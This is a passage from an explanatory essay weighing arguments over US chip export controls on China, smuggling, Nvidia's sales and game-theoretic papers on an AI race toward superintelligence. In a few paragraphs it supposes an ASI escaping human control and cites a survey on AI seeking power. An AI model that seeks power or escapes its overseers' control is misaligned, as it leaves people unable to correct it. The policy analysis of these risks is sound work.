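Critics also argue that, in the longer term, the controls push China to make its own chips. Huang told investors in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position", as AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. After a trip to Beijing with Trump in 2026, he said China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

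According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment rose from less than 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In December 2025, the Chinese government began to require chip factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Over ten years, the American share of China's equipment imports fell from 23% to 9%.

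Neither version of the argument assumes much about ASI, but the self-reliance version is much stronger if ASI is far away, because a Chinese chip industry that caught up in 2036 would not affect a race that ended in 2029.

#### The missing comparison

Even if the gap is shrinking under the controls, it might have shrunk more without them. Judging the policy requires comparing today's Chinese laboratories with what they would have been if they could have bought every chip they wanted. In the formula Cotra uses, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of discovery for the same number of researchers. A laboratory that stays five months behind with so few chips might be level with the leaders if it had as many as they do. McGuire has no doubt that China would have built some of the world's largest data centres without the controls.

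McGuire says the controls become more punishing as the cost of training a frontier model grows, so he wasn't surprised that China still had good models in 2025. Supporters of the controls can misuse this argument. If they take a small gap between American and Chinese models to mean that the controls haven't had much effect yet, and a large gap to mean that they are working, no result could count against the controls.

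The rule on overseas data centres is a fairer test because it removes compute that several laboratories were using. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect its releases to slow sharply if it loses all of that compute. If Moonshot and its rivals keep their old pace in 2027 despite strict enforcement, Graylin's case will be much stronger.

Smuggling complicates the comparison. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, equivalent to roughly a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China, because the goods pass through other countries. Not all of these servers contain AI chips, but many are far too expensive to be anything other than AI servers. Dent (2026) reports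 in *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China* that Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia chips had reached China this way.

Chinese laboratories therefore relied on American chips to keep up, which weakens the claim that they don't need them. But leaks count against the controls, which should be judged by how well they work in practice. The controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories somewhat, but fell well short of what their designers wanted.

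#### Does it matter if the gap is only a few months?

Mallaby once supported the controls but now has doubts. He argues that a lag of three to six months hardly matters, because companies and armies can gain or lose more time than that in putting a model to use. Graylin gives the example of the Pentagon, which can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work. Planners of recent American operations in Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old.

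McGuire replies that being ahead in technology has value of its own, and that no advantage in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. Mallaby's argument is also weaker for AI laboratories, which can use a new model immediately, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion will care more about those months than Mallaby does.

#### How much faster?

The controls have almost certainly sped up the development of China's chip industry, but how much is much less clear. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that Xi had called for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors in October 2025 and that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for the industry that December, citing both as signs of Beijing's determination (Pottinger, 2026). Beijing approved the money at about the time Washington was moving to allow H200 sales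 to China, so the offer of better American chips did not change its plans.

Graylin could fairly reply that by then, after years of bans and reversals, no sensible Chinese official would have relied on an American promise to keep selling chips. But China had made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, long before the AI controls. The controls probably sped up a shift to domestic chips that was coming anyway.

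Graylin's position is more moderate than the claim that controls fail, and harder to refute. He concedes that the controls on chipmaking have limited Chinese companies in the near term and leave them one or two generations behind, and that controls might gain time in a war. He would keep controls aimed at real military threats and at nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but drop the attempt to hold back all advanced AI.

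### Chinese laboratories cannot compete

Few people argue openly that China is too weak for chip sales to matter, but officials come close when they say Chinese AI is far behind and still approve sales. Lutnick said in September 2025 that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and a few months later his department was reviewing applications to sell H200s to China. Huang (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate. He says America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which would let it sell older chips to China without losing the lead.

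The argument assumes that America leads because of something other than chips, such as better researchers or richer investors. It also assumes that ASI is far off or that the lead is large enough to last until someone builds it.

But the shortage of chips may be the reason Chinese laboratories are behind. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2025 that people had overhyped DeepSeek and that it was not a threat. He added that it "might become a closer competitor" if it had as much compute as it wanted, Triolo reports. *Moolenaar* (2025), a House Select Committee on China press release about a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, credits American export controls for China's weak chip production. Clark and Moolenaar both want tight controls, so they have a reason to believe the controls are working, but in China, Alibaba's Justin Lin and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng have given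 much the same explanation.

The 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong would equal about 240,000 B300s in computing power. That is 13% of what OpenAI was expected to have at the end of 2026, but two-thirds of what ByteDance's AI laboratory was expected to have and about five times what DeepSeek was. Selling them would not let China overtake the United States in compute, but it could greatly increase the computing power of any single laboratory that got a large share of them.

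Chips are probably only part of the explanation. Martin Lau said in 2025 that Tencent had enough chips for several generations of models, and many Chinese data centres stood partly idle in 2024. But SemiAnalysis, using public trade records, counted at least $11 billion worth of suspicious shipments through Southeast Asia in 2026. Companies probably wouldn't pay so much and take such legal risks for chips that made little difference.

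### Selling keeps China dependent

Huang's first principle is that "our nation is best served when the world's AI infrastructure" runs on American technology. The argument is that Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write software that is slow and expensive to move to Huawei's. Nvidia also spends some of the revenue from these sales on better chips, while Huawei loses customers whose money and complaints would have helped it improve. The financier Louis-Vincent Gave, quoted in AsiaOne, compares Nvidia to a drug dealer who gets a customer hooked to gain power over him.

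Making China dependent on American chips takes years, so the argument for selling them holds only if ASI is fairly distant. If ASI could arrive in three years, chips sold today would strengthen Chinese laboratories during the years that mattered, and the dependence would come too late to be useful.

Amodei rejects the strategy. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026. He thinks China will develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. Beijing's conduct supports him, since Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of H200s that Washington had already approved.

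Dependence gives the United States leverage over Chinese buyers only if it might one day cut off their supply, and buyers who expect that will look for another supplier. The Internet Governance Project similarly warns that countries that use trade links as weapons end up with fewer links. Washington blocked and then unblocked sales of the H20 chip within four months in 2025, so Chinese buyers had good reason to expect another ban.

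A weaker version of the argument survives this criticism. Graylin says most Chinese models are still designed for Nvidia chips, though several are being adapted to Chinese ones. As long as most rely on Nvidia, the global spread of Chinese open-weight models helps to sell American hardware, which is a commercial benefit even if it never gives Washington power over Beijing.

Huang also says that China has all the chips it needs, which weakens his case, because a country with enough chips doesn't depend much on anyone. He could mean that China has enough for now and that sales would slow its move to better Chinese chips, but then the dependence he wants is already fading. Nvidia would profit from the sales. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties questioned him sharply about smuggled chips on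 3 December. In his statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. None of this makes his argument wrong, but Beijing's refusal to buy the chips weakens it considerably.

### The race itself is the danger

The remaining argument comes from people who take ASI very seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes, as supporters of a race do, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, racing is a terrible idea.

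They describe three dangers. The first is war. If Chinese leaders thought American ASI would make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building it. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to understand what ASI meant, if the project stayed secret, or if China believed it could still win. But if China didn't understand ASI, it wouldn't be racing. The data centres would be too big to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

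Another danger is that people could lose control of an ASI. To beat every army and every rival AI, the system would need to improve extremely quickly, leaving people very little time to find new ways to control it. Finally, the small group controlling an American ASI could threaten the democracy it was supposed to protect, because a system that nobody abroad could resist would be just as hard to resist at home.

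#### Two ways to do the sums

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*. In their example, two countries that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore wants to hold back if it expects the other to.

If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the two countries would need only a little trust, and inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to think the other was at least 50% likely to hold back.

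*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with the less hopeful numbers that supporters of a race might use, then adjusts them. The table shows what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections | 3 | 1 |

Given the values that supporters assign to each outcome, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between two countries because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only some of these, since it would not stop a dictator from misusing ASI or a frightened rival from starting a war. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping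 when a model fails. They also assign a lower value to racing alone, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that one country's racing makes its rival much more likely to race. If racing made the rival certain to race, it would be worth 1, and holding back would be worth more as long as the rival was more than one-third likely to hold back too. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is sure to race regardless.

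The claim that countries can influence each other is plausible but hard to test, and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War gives it only mixed support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same question, using a mathematical model to explore why self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues put more weight on the risk of losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States would use a lead for safety, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether ASI would follow human intentions. They recommend sharing safety research even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action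 links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side would benefit if the other lost control of a bomb.

#### Do chip controls make the race safer or more dangerous?

People who share these fears disagree about chip controls. *The Manhattan Trap* does not discuss them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the two main priorities of a country that wants to race are slowing down its competitor and removing limits on its own developers. Beijing can infer from a policy of slowing it down that Washington expects the race to have a winner.

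Triolo believes the controls have blocked cooperation on safety and made war over Taiwan more likely. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with them, it might take action it would not otherwise consider. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning leads to a similar worry. A country that thinks it can still win the race has less reason to attack, so controls tight enough to make China's position hopeless could remove one of its reasons not to.

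Others want the controls because they fear a race. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down and also opposes selling chips to China. If one country falls well behind, the other has more time to be careful. Controls might also make the leading country less afraid to stop. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The government considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds ASI because 10% is the smaller risk. If chip controls cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5%, the same government would do better to stop.

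Chips may also help enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on ASI would be easier to verify than one on military AI in general, partly because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Countries could also verify compliance through inspections and devices built into the chips. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build ASI on widely available hardware in the long run, so any agreement based on chips would work only for a limited time.

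The diplomacy of 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of Triolo's claim. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the same day the United States restricted Chinese use of overseas data centres, and Trump still spoke of joint guardrails afterwards. Talks can evidently take place alongside controls, though nobody knows whether they will produce anything.

The two camps differ largely over what America does with the time it gains. If American companies keep competing with each other at full speed, the controls slow China but leave in place the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. If Washington limited its own companies, or offered China more chips in exchange for limits that both sides could verify, the controls could help end the race. Graylin's warning about self-reliance applies to such a deal, because the better China's own chips become, the less it will give up to get American ones.

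### Which arguments fit together

Politicians and companies who want to sell chips to China sometimes use whichever argument suits the occasion, even though some of the arguments conflict. The clearest conflict is between the claim that the controls have failed because Chinese laboratories compete anyway and the claim that selling chips is harmless because those laboratories cannot compete. The first implies that the gap between Chinese and American laboratories is small, while the second implies that it is large and likely to last. Chinese models do win users without matching the best American ones, but anyone who reconciles the two claims this way must still explain why more chips would not help close the remaining gap.

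Other combinations work only in part:

- Someone who thinks ASI is decades away can still fear a race to it, but that fear gives them little reason to change chip policy now.
- Huang can believe that Chinese laboratories compete anyway and that selling keeps China dependent, as long as he doesn't also say that China has all the chips it needs.
- If Chinese laboratories cannot compete, a dangerous race could still take place among American companies, but selling chips to China might add another runner.
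- Chip sales might calm relations between the two countries, but they would also speed up Chinese AI, so a person who fears a race would probably want limits on ASI in return.

The other pairs are compatible. Rendall and colleagues, for example, think both that China isn't clearly racing and that a race would be a disaster.

| | ASI is not near | China is not racing | Labs compete anyway | Labs cannot compete | Selling creates dependence |
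|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China is not racing** | Yes | | | | |
| **Labs compete anyway** | Yes | Yes | | | |
| **Labs cannot compete** | Yes | Yes | No | | |
| **Selling creates dependence** | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | |
| **The race is the danger** | In part | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
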